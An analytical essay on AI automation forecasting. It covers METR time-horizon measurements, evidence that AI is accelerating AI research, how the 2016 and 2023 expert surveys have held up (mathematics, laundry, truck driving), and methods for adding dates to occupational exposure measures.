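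Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the forecasts came from AI researchers, who were predicting when their own occupation would be fully automatable.

### How long a task AI can finish

Much of the argument draws on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, skilled people first do the tasks to show how long each one takes. Then METR fits a curve for each AI system, which can be written as

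P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)))

where P(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *a* reflects the system's general ability, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is e^(*a*/*b*). The 80% horizon is shorter, by a factor of 4 if *b* is 1 and by a factor of 16 if *b* is 0.5.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 590 hours by March 2028, or three and a half months of full-time work, which is long enough for a modest research project.

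The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

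The same proportional increase in task length is also harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Extending time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to five hours. The early part of METR's trend exaggerates how much AI improved, but horizons passed 30 minutes long ago.

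Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need in order to replace a person. The AI Futures Project used to choose one to forecast when coding would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list this uncertainty as a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite horizon is the right one. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

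### What happens inside the companies

OpenAI measured how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. It estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with OpenAI reporting 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

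A system can complete some tasks lasting a few days under direction, as a "research intern" would, and still fail more than half of shorter tasks when working alone. These results therefore cast doubt on the "research intern" description without ruling it out. The 46% success rate is a better guide to how much of the job still needs a person.

The evidence from Anthropic is more dramatic and harder to check. METR investigated inside the company before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's AI was improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the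 current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it had recently sold shares to the public, and fast progress appeals to investors. METR is a nonprofit, but it acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it access to models and free use of them.

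### The case for a date within two years

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

AI improves through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double total progress while computing power grows as before. That is three times as fast if *s* is a half and two and a half times if *s* is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

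Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling it without more computing power would require four to nine times as much work from researchers. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would need to do ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

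That speed-up could compound, because better AI makes the next improvement come sooner. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even their most aggressive model, published in August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Their extrapolations now put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

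That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. The main model gave later dates when it included an estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May. If METR's figure turns out to be nearer the bottom of its range, the forecasts should move later again.

OpenAI's figures give some separate support. Between March and October, the odds of success on a two-to-four-hour task rose from about 0.3 to 0.85. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, the success rate would reach 90% in about February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target. This projection uses only two data points and covers only tasks of half a day or less, but the target doesn't look absurd in comparison.

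Patel adds an argument from mathematics, where AI advanced extremely fast once it could check its own answers. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, since an agent can try thousands of new training methods and measure whether each one lowers the error on a test.

### From finishing tasks to replacing the researcher

AI could make research ten times as fast and the job could still need a person. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and a researcher did the rest at normal speed, research would go ten times as fast, but it would stop without the researcher. As AI's share of the work grows, the part left to the researcher also becomes the most valuable part of the job. The evidence from Anthropic is about speed, so we can't tell from it whether that part is shrinking.

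Real work also seems to be much harder for AI than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that at 80% success, the projected horizon for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The gap grew between June and October.

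Using an 80% success rate makes the contrast starker. A curve through 80% on 12-minute tasks and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of around three hours falls to 50% at about two hours, compared with METR's 27 hours. The gap is still thirteenfold, but real tasks contain problems that skill cannot fix. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or badly described, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Naam's comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures and may be ahead.

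The difference between benchmarks and real work probably depends on whether an agent can tell that it has failed. A project made of ten three-hour tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, would have about a one in 2,400 chance of being finished if every task had to work the first time. Yet the best models METR has tested succeed half the time on tasks nearly 30 hours long. When a program crashes or a score is too low, an agent can try again, which makes it much more likely to finish.

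Agents can't easily do the parts of research that take judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard because it may take a year to find out that a choice was bad. That delay also makes it hard to train AI to choose well.

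A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that the essay's claims did not match what they saw. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed, replying that it is naive to assume that a system such as GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. The disagreement is over how long that weakness will last.

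On this evidence, AI seems likely to be able to do most of the hands-on work of AI research under supervision by 2028, and OpenAI may well meet its target. Whether AI could do the job unaided is much less certain, since it would also have to choose the problems and recognize bad results. The best public evidence on that is METR's evaluation-design task, on which models have so far scored zero. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may not last. But no published evidence justifies confidence that it will disappear in 2027 or persist until the second half of the century.

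## How the forecasts have held up

Forecasts about single tasks and benchmark scores are the easiest to check, and enough have come due since 2016 to give a rough picture of how good the forecasters are. Employment forecasts are just as easy to check, but the first ones on Metaculus are for 2027. Most forecasts that a whole occupation will be fully automatable can't be scored yet. Truck driving is the exception, because respondents to the 2016 survey gave even odds that it would be fully automatable by about now.

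### The tasks in the 2016 survey

In February 2023, Levermore scored the survey's forecasts for all 32 short-term tasks, using the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group. For each task, Levermore took the probability that respondents had given of its being achieved within five and a half years and rounded it down to 10%, 50% or 90%, counting anything below 10% as 10%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

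The respondents were close on the total. Levermore estimated that their answers implied about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. More likely tasks also tended to come true more often:

| Forecast chance within 5.5 years | Tasks | Judged feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The six successes in the second row account for over 70% of the total error. They include writing simple Python code, transcribing speech in a noisy room and answering open-ended factual questions. The forecast probability of each was rounded down to 10%, so each added 0.81 to the total. Rounding made the respondents look slightly worse than they were. For transcription, a straight line between their 10% and 50% dates gives 14%, which would have added 0.74.

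The score depends heavily on a few judgment calls. Three months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high grades. Changing that verdict would raise the score by 0.025, and changing one more like it would bring the score to 0.26, which is worse than the score from answering 50% every time. Levermore's 90% confidence range for the number of feasible tasks was 7 to 15.

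Levermore also tested whether the respondents had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Multiplying every forecast wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks gave 0.31, so the respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first. But they didn't know the order well, since someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave every task a 31% chance, would have matched their score of 0.21.

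Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics, and the table of results supports this. With Levermore's rounding, the forecasts implied about one success among the three question-answering tasks and the Python task, and AI succeeded at all four. They implied three or four successes among ten tasks that involved playing games or controlling a robot, and AI succeeded only at poker. These groups are small, and patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, but later events fit this one.

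### The answers that nobody could score in 2023

Levermore left out the fixed-years group because the earliest date its members were asked about was ten years away. Levermore also disputed AI Impacts' claim that this group consistently expected slower progress, finding that it did so on only five of ten tasks.

The ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, so researchers can now compare the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years groups directly. The fixed-years group expected slower progress, so it would have done worse on Python and better on robots. On composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance by 2026 and the fixed-years group gave 27.5%. If the task is feasible, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.53, respectively. If it isn't, they are 0.25 and 0.08.

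That comparison would also be a fairer test of the survey as a whole, since the published dates combine both groups' answers.

### Mathematics, decades early

The largest known errors are in mathematics. In 2016 the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems within ten years and a 50% chance within 50 years. By 2023 the combined forecast for a 50% chance had fallen to 22 years, or 2045. VentureBeat lists that figure along with 27 years, or 2050, for a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem.

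In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

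In their survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could take a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and "solve one without more input from humans." The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet that wording. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as having found it "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

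Navier–Stokes fits the wording much better. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on September 1, without expecting it to solve any. Up to 10,000 agents worked at once over about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system" and includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

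There are two reasons to doubt that the agents worked "without more input from humans". First, somebody at OpenAI may have steered them during those 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits "mathematicians at OpenAI". Second, there is a dispute over earlier work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster told reporters that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of it before publication, but can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's sessions helped train its models.

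Neither point changes the conclusion much. Every model learns from human mathematics, and the survey's question is about what a well-funded lab could do within a year if it tried. Some lab could probably repeat this with less help by late 2027, so the milestone has probably been met, about 24 years before the date by which forecasters gave it a 50% chance.

The milestone for publishable theorems has three parts. AI has to prove them "routinely", do it "autonomously", and come up with the theorems itself.

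| Requirement | Evidence by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely | OpenAI released about 700 results at once in October | Yes |
| Autonomously | OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes | Probably |
| Generating the theorems | Claude found a new theorem while working on something else | Partly |

The October release, described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), mostly concerned problems that people had given to the model, so it isn't good evidence for the third part. A better example comes from August 2026, when Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a new result along the way, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. One such result doesn't show that AI can routinely choose interesting theorems, so a strict judge could still mark this milestone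 as not met, although it seems very unlikely to take until 2045.

The respondents missed by a wide margin on the two mathematics milestones, though the two are so similar that they amount to one surprise. If an event has the same chance of happening every year and reaches even odds after 27 years, its chance of happening within three years is about 7%. If it reaches even odds after 22 years, the chance is 9%. An expert who makes many forecasts should still expect some events with a 7% chance to happen.

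Other forecasters with much newer information missed it too. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though the question had only 17 forecasters and required a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

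Some of the 2023 survey's less ambitious milestones also look feasible, but closer to their forecast dates. Respondents gave even odds that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model, or build a website that takes payments, from a short set of instructions. Given the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured, a lab that seriously tried could almost certainly get AI to do either task now. The forecasts were therefore perhaps two years too late, which is a small error by the standards of this field.

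### Laundry and wiring

Respondents in 2016 were far too optimistic about when a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee. The group asked for the year by which this would be 90% likely answered 2026, and the group asked how likely it was by 2026 answered 55%.

In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes, but it was much slower than a practiced person. The milestone requires speed as well as quality, and speed tends to improve late, after a robot has become reliable. If no lab can yet match the store employee, the penalty for the forecast is 0.81 for the fixed-probabilities group and 0.30 for the fixed-years group. If a lab could do it within a year of trying, the penalties fall to 0.01 and 0.20. The first possibility seems more likely, but not by enough to score the forecast without a timed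 trial.

In 2023, respondents still thought it would be several years before machines had an even chance of being able to do laundry. Their estimate was eight months earlier than the previous year's, but Grace and colleagues found that the change was not significant, with a confidence interval of more than three years in either direction.

The 2023 survey asked for the first time about wiring a new house. A machine would have to physically install the wiring, given a one-sentence request and the same information about the house that an electrician would get. Respondents gave even odds of this being possible by 2040, 17 years after the survey. Electricians still do this work three years later, which is consistent with the forecast but only weak evidence for it.

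### The panel's forecast of time horizons

LEAP's spring 2026 forecast has the advantage that somebody else measures the outcome. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

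| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Even-odds date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That was above the public's median forecast, 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with almost eight months left in the forecast period.

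The medians were low even given what people knew in April. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, whereas METR's earlier results showed the horizon doubling roughly every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate the record would have reached 6.4 hours by December 31. Panelists may have doubted that the trend would continue, or they may have known that 80% horizons are harder to extend. Some probably thought that doubling once in the rest of the year was already a lot.

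By November, the 50% horizon had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The 80% horizon would be above 3.5 hours unless it were nearly eight times shorter than the 50% horizon. The figures in Ramez Naam's October comparison of benchmarks with real work imply a projected 80% horizon of six to seven hours, so the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low by a factor of about two. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by early 2027, at least a year before the superforecasters' date and three years before the experts'.

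These estimates are rough. METR changed its tasks in November, and panelists were presumably forecasting results on the old ones. Few tasks are this long, so horizons of this length depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. But the range where Fithian found easy gains ends at half an hour, so going from 1.5 hours to 3 or 6 is real progress on the kind of task METR uses.

The crowd has not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reviews two earlier analyses of Metaculus forecasts on AI. The first, from July 2021, covered 64 questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. The second, from March 2023, found that they had scored worse on some AI questions than on Metaculus questions in general. Forecasters who remembered being too early in 2021 had some reason to be cautious in 2026.

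### Truck driving as a test of the occupation dates

In 2016 both groups gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within ten years, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2027. The 2023 respondents put that date at about 2035.

Driverless trucks carry freight on public highways. In spring 2025 Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston without a human driving, and it added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso later that year. Within weeks of the first launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat to observe, at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Another company, Kodiak, was by then using trucks with nobody inside to carry sand on private roads in the West Texas oil fields. The number of routes has probably grown since.

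The Texas routes offer the easiest conditions for a driverless truck, which repeats the same trip on long, straight roads in a dry climate. The survey's definition covers the whole occupation, including driving through snow and on crowded city streets, and backing up to an unfamiliar loading dock. A driver also inspects the truck, secures the load, puts out warning triangles after a breakdown and gets the customer's signature. On the Texas routes, people at either end do much of this work. Some of the remaining tasks could move to other workers permanently, but then an unaided machine still wouldn't be doing the truck driver's job.

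It seems very unlikely that a well-funded company could, in 2026, build a machine that does all of a driver's work better and more cheaply than the driver, given how much effort has gone into the highway part alone.

A 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so no result could have shown whether the 2016 forecast was good or bad. Scoring all four occupations together helps a little. The fixed-years group's chances of full automation within ten years ranged from 50% for truck drivers to 0% for AI researchers. If none of these jobs is fully automatable yet, the average penalty is 0.09. That is much lower than the 0.21 for tasks, but two of the four questions were easy, and nearly anyone in 2016 would have predicted that surgeons' work would not be fully automatable by 2026.

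The forecast's 90% date will be more informative. In the fixed-probabilities group, that date was 2036 for both truck drivers and retail salespersons. If people are still clearly better at either job in 2036, the group's forecast will have been overconfident as well as too early.

### Whether the occupation dates should move earlier

The argument for moving the occupation dates earlier starts from the fact that the same people forecast both tasks and occupations, using the same method, in the same few weeks. They expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in 2050 and to automate their own job, AI researcher, later still. If the first date was 24 years too late, their reasons for the second need re-examining, because many of them presumably thought that both required a kind of original reasoning that AI would not have for decades.

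A small calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave a 10% chance to a "fast" world, in which AI would reach expert-level reasoning within a few years, and a 90% chance to a "slow" one. AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 in the fast world and a 1% chance in the slow world. If AI solves the problem by then, the probability of being in the fast world rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.009), or about 77%. Any forecast of when an occupation will be automated that assumed the slow world should then move much earlier.

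One objection to the calculation is that it treats AI progress as uniform across tasks. The forecaster may have been wrong only about mathematics, where AI can check its own answers in a way it can't when running a research group or calming an angry customer. Williams describes a possible world in which AI solves the hardest mathematics problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Newsroom America reports a similar view from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks.

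Cost also makes it hard to infer occupation dates from the task results, because only the occupation questions require machines to be cheaper than people. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes. This counts as a complete success on the task, but spending that much would not save a mathematician's employer money. The price of a given ability usually falls quickly, so cost is a reason to expect a delay of years rather than decades.

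Checking long-range forecasts early also biases the results. If a task forecast for 2045 is achieved in 2026, the forecast was too late, but nobody can tell before 2045 whether it was too early. In the 2023 survey, all but six of the 39 tasks had a date within ten years by which they were given a 50% chance of being achieved, and most of those dates haven't arrived. Scoring the survey now will catch the tasks achieved earlier than forecast but miss those that will turn out late. The 2016 survey, which has had more time to be tested, produced plenty of both.

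Respondents to later surveys reacted to how the 2016 forecasts had held up by moving most dates later. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks and found that 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Later dates were sensible for robots, but moving every date later would have been a mistake, as would moving every date earlier now.

The evidence supports earlier dates for some occupations but not others. The 2023 date for AI researchers should move earlier, probably by decades, because it rested on doubts about reasoning and coding that later progress has mostly overturned. The same holds for other desk jobs in which a computer can check most of the output. For truck drivers and surgeons, progress in mathematics is weak evidence, and the record on physical tasks gives no reason to expect automation sooner than the 2023 respondents did. Better reasoning might speed up robotics research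 and change that, but so far the forecasts for robots have mostly been too early. Retail sales falls in between, because AI can handle conversations with customers well before robots can fold clothes.

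## Using forecasts to build forward-looking exposure measures

The main surveys of AI researchers give automation dates for only a few occupations, while exposure measures cover nearly every occupation but usually have no dates. A measure that combined the two would estimate how much of each job machines could do in 2030, 2035 and so on. Researchers have worked on parts of this since 2013, when two Oxford academics used judgments about 70 occupations to score 702 occupations.

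### Scores without dates

Most exposure measures rate tasks by what AI can do at one point in time, so they go out of date as models improve. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains that the researchers who popularized exposure scores for frontier AI began by specifying what models of the time could do.

Some exposure measures include no estimate of when occupations could be automated. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations by the abilities that robot developers are aiming for, without accounting for what current robots can do, so an occupation with a high score might be automatable in 2028 or in 2060.

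A few exposure indexes are forward-looking. The review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes one by Dominski and Lee that rates occupations at five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to AI agents. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how well each task suits reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Both indexes suggest which work might become exposed to AI next, but they don't estimate when.

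To add dates to an exposure measure, researchers need a statement that is either true or false in a given year, such as "Unaided machines can do this task better and more cheaply than workers." Experts can then estimate the probability that it will be true in that year. Exposure itself has no single date, because a task can be slightly exposed now and more exposed later.

### Seventy labels for 702 occupations

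In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) worked with machine learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department to label 70 occupations. They picked the occupations they felt most confident about, read their O\*NET descriptions, and gave each one a 1 if they thought all its tasks were automatable and a 0 otherwise. Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1.

Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations. O\*NET rates the level of different abilities each occupation requires. They chose nine of these ratings to reflect the abilities they thought would be hardest for computers: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. The model learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels, then used the ratings to estimate each occupation's probability of being automatable.

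To test the model, they trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. In about 89% of pairs, it gave the occupation labeled automatable a higher probability than the one labeled non-automatable. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, though that pattern could still be wrong.

Frey and Osborne's best-known result is that 47% of US employment was in occupations with at least a 70% probability of being automatable. They described these jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

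The date is the weakest part of the forecast in "The Future of Employment". The labelling question asked about "state of the art computer-controlled equipment", which means existing technology, and the time frame of a decade or two was added when the results were interpreted. The paper also suggests reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated first. But a probability without a date can't be converted into a year. Someone could be 95% sure that one job will become automatable in 30 years, and only 50% sure that another will become automatable next year, with the alternative being never.

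People also misread the scores as the share of a job's tasks that machines could do. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) asks what it means to tell workers that their job is 87% automatable. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) interprets such a score as the probability that the whole job can be automated, given the job's nine ratings.

The choice of ratings also built in an assumption about which jobs would be automated first. Frey and Osborne expected these to be transportation, office and production jobs, and thought science and engineering jobs were safer because they require creativity. They gave the example of mathematicians, whose tasks include developing new principles. AI has since proved famous theorems, but no machine can yet do all of a truck driver's job. The model's predictions would keep the same error until somebody relabelled the occupations.

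### Asking more people for labels

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups. Respondents judged which ones were at risk of automation in the next two decades:

| Group | People | Mean number at risk | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 |
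| Frey and Osborne's labels | – | 37 | – |

The two expert groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both chose significantly fewer occupations than the non-experts. Experts also expected human-level AI much later. The median date by which AI experts gave it a 50% chance was 2061, compared with 2039 for non-experts.

The non-experts' median matches the original labels exactly, but this is less reassuring than it looks because these respondents were readers of a news website who reached the survey through an article about Frey and Osborne's study. The survey's layout may also have influenced all respondents. Each page listed five of the remaining occupations that the Oxford model rated most at risk and five it rated least at risk, so anyone who marked half of every page would have marked 35 occupations in total.

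Walsh did not retrain the model on the new labels, so nobody knows how much the experts' caution would have lowered the 47% estimate. Frey and Osborne found that their results changed little when they trained on different subsets of the 70 occupations, but they used their own labels throughout that test.

Yes-or-no labels also lose information. If all 200 experts thought a job had a 55% chance of being automatable, all 200 might vote "yes", and the job would look certain to be automatable. Asking each expert for a probability avoids this.

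### Rating tasks instead of jobs

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 experts whether existing technology could automate individual tasks. The experts rated each task from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). Together, they covered the five most important tasks in each of 70 occupations and gave 4,599 ratings, or about 13 per task.

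To combine the ratings, the researchers gave more weight to experts who tended to agree with the others. This filters out careless answers, but it also reduces the influence of an expert who is right when most of the field is wrong. The method also pushed the combined ratings toward the ends of the scale, which hides some of the disagreement among experts.

A model then extended the ratings to 2,067 work activities, which are groups of similar tasks from different occupations. It came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time. Always guessing the average rating would have been that close 57.5% of the time, only seven percentage points less often. The gain may be small partly because the model described each task using the skill, knowledge and ability ratings of the whole occupation, which don't distinguish a salesperson's cleaning from their advice to customers.

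Duckworth and colleagues call their survey "nowcasting" and deliberately did not ask for predictions, so their ratings describe a single date. The same survey with questions about future years would provide most of the data needed for a forward-looking measure.

### From task forecasts to a score for each year

None of the measures discussed here uses dates that experts gave for individual tasks, although a less prominent index may do so. Researchers could build one as follows:

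1. List the tasks in an occupation. O\*NET is the obvious starting point, but it has gaps. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no O\*NET counterpart.
2. Ask experts when each task will be automatable by the AI Impacts standard. Fit a curve to each expert's answers and average the curves to get F*ᵢ*(*t*), the probability that task *i* is automatable by year *t*.
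3. Give each task a weight *wᵢ*, the share of working time it takes up.
4. For each year, multiply every task's probability by its weight and add up the results:

E(*t*) = *w*₁F₁(*t*) + *w*₂F₂(*t*) + … + *wₙ*F*ₙ*(*t*)

E(*t*) is the expected share of today's working time in that job that machines could handle by year *t*.

Until recently, the weights were hard to find because O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes each time. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which task takes longer in each of many pairs. They then calculated durations that fit these judgments and add up to a normal working day, which gave them time shares for nearly 18,000 tasks.

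Weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them can change an occupation's exposure score a great deal. By one common method, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to AI, including keeping treatment records and planning treatment. Those tasks take up only an estimated 16% of therapists' time, because they spend most of the day giving massages. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations.

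Importance ratings are a poor substitute for data on how much time workers spend on each task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* recalculated an older exposure measure and found that weighting by importance made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.986 between the two versions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of barbers, who rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important but probably spend far more time cutting hair.

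The table shows the calculation for an imaginary hotel receptionist, with invented numbers:

| Task | Share of time | Chance automatable by 2030 | Chance automatable by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings and payments | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Answering questions | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Handling complaints | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Carrying luggage | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| **Expected automatable share** | | **46%** | **78%** |
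| **Chance of all four, if independent** | | **1%** | **20%** |
| **Highest possible chance of all four** | | **10%** | **40%** |

The 2035 share is 0.4 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 78%. The probability that the whole job will be automatable is lower. If the tasks are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 20%. It can't exceed 40% however the tasks are related, because the whole job includes carrying luggage, which has only a 40% chance of being automatable by then.

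The tasks probably aren't independent, since one advance in AI can help with several of them. That would put the chance of full automation between 20% and 40%. In the extreme case, the tasks always become automatable in the same order, from bookings to luggage. Machines would then have a 40% chance of being able to do all of them by 2035 and a 10% chance of being able to do none, compared with a 0.4% chance of none if the tasks were independent. The expected share is 78% either way, so an index should also include the chance of full automation.

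Experts could also estimate the chance for the whole job directly. If they answered 5% for the receptionist, they might be thinking of work that isn't on the list or reacting to the word "occupation", as respondents to the AI Impacts survey seem to have done.

Average exposure can also be a misleading guide to how useful partial automation would be. *The Jagged Global Economy* points out that two occupations with the same average exposure may be affected differently if their tasks form chains or if one task holds up the rest. If a machine did the tasks that take up 90% of a hotel receptionist's time, the hotel would still need someone at the desk if guests arrived with luggage all day.

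A survey covering all 2,067 work activities would need about 27,000 answers to match the 13 ratings per task that Duckworth and colleagues collected. That is ambitious but plausible, since the 2023 AI Impacts survey collected nearly 18,000 answers about dates. A smaller survey could ask experts when AI will reach each of a few stages of capability, and researchers could then use an index like Dominski and Lee's to estimate what machines could do at each stage. The index would need new stages, because AI agents, its last stage, already exist.

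### Carrying the uncertainty into the score

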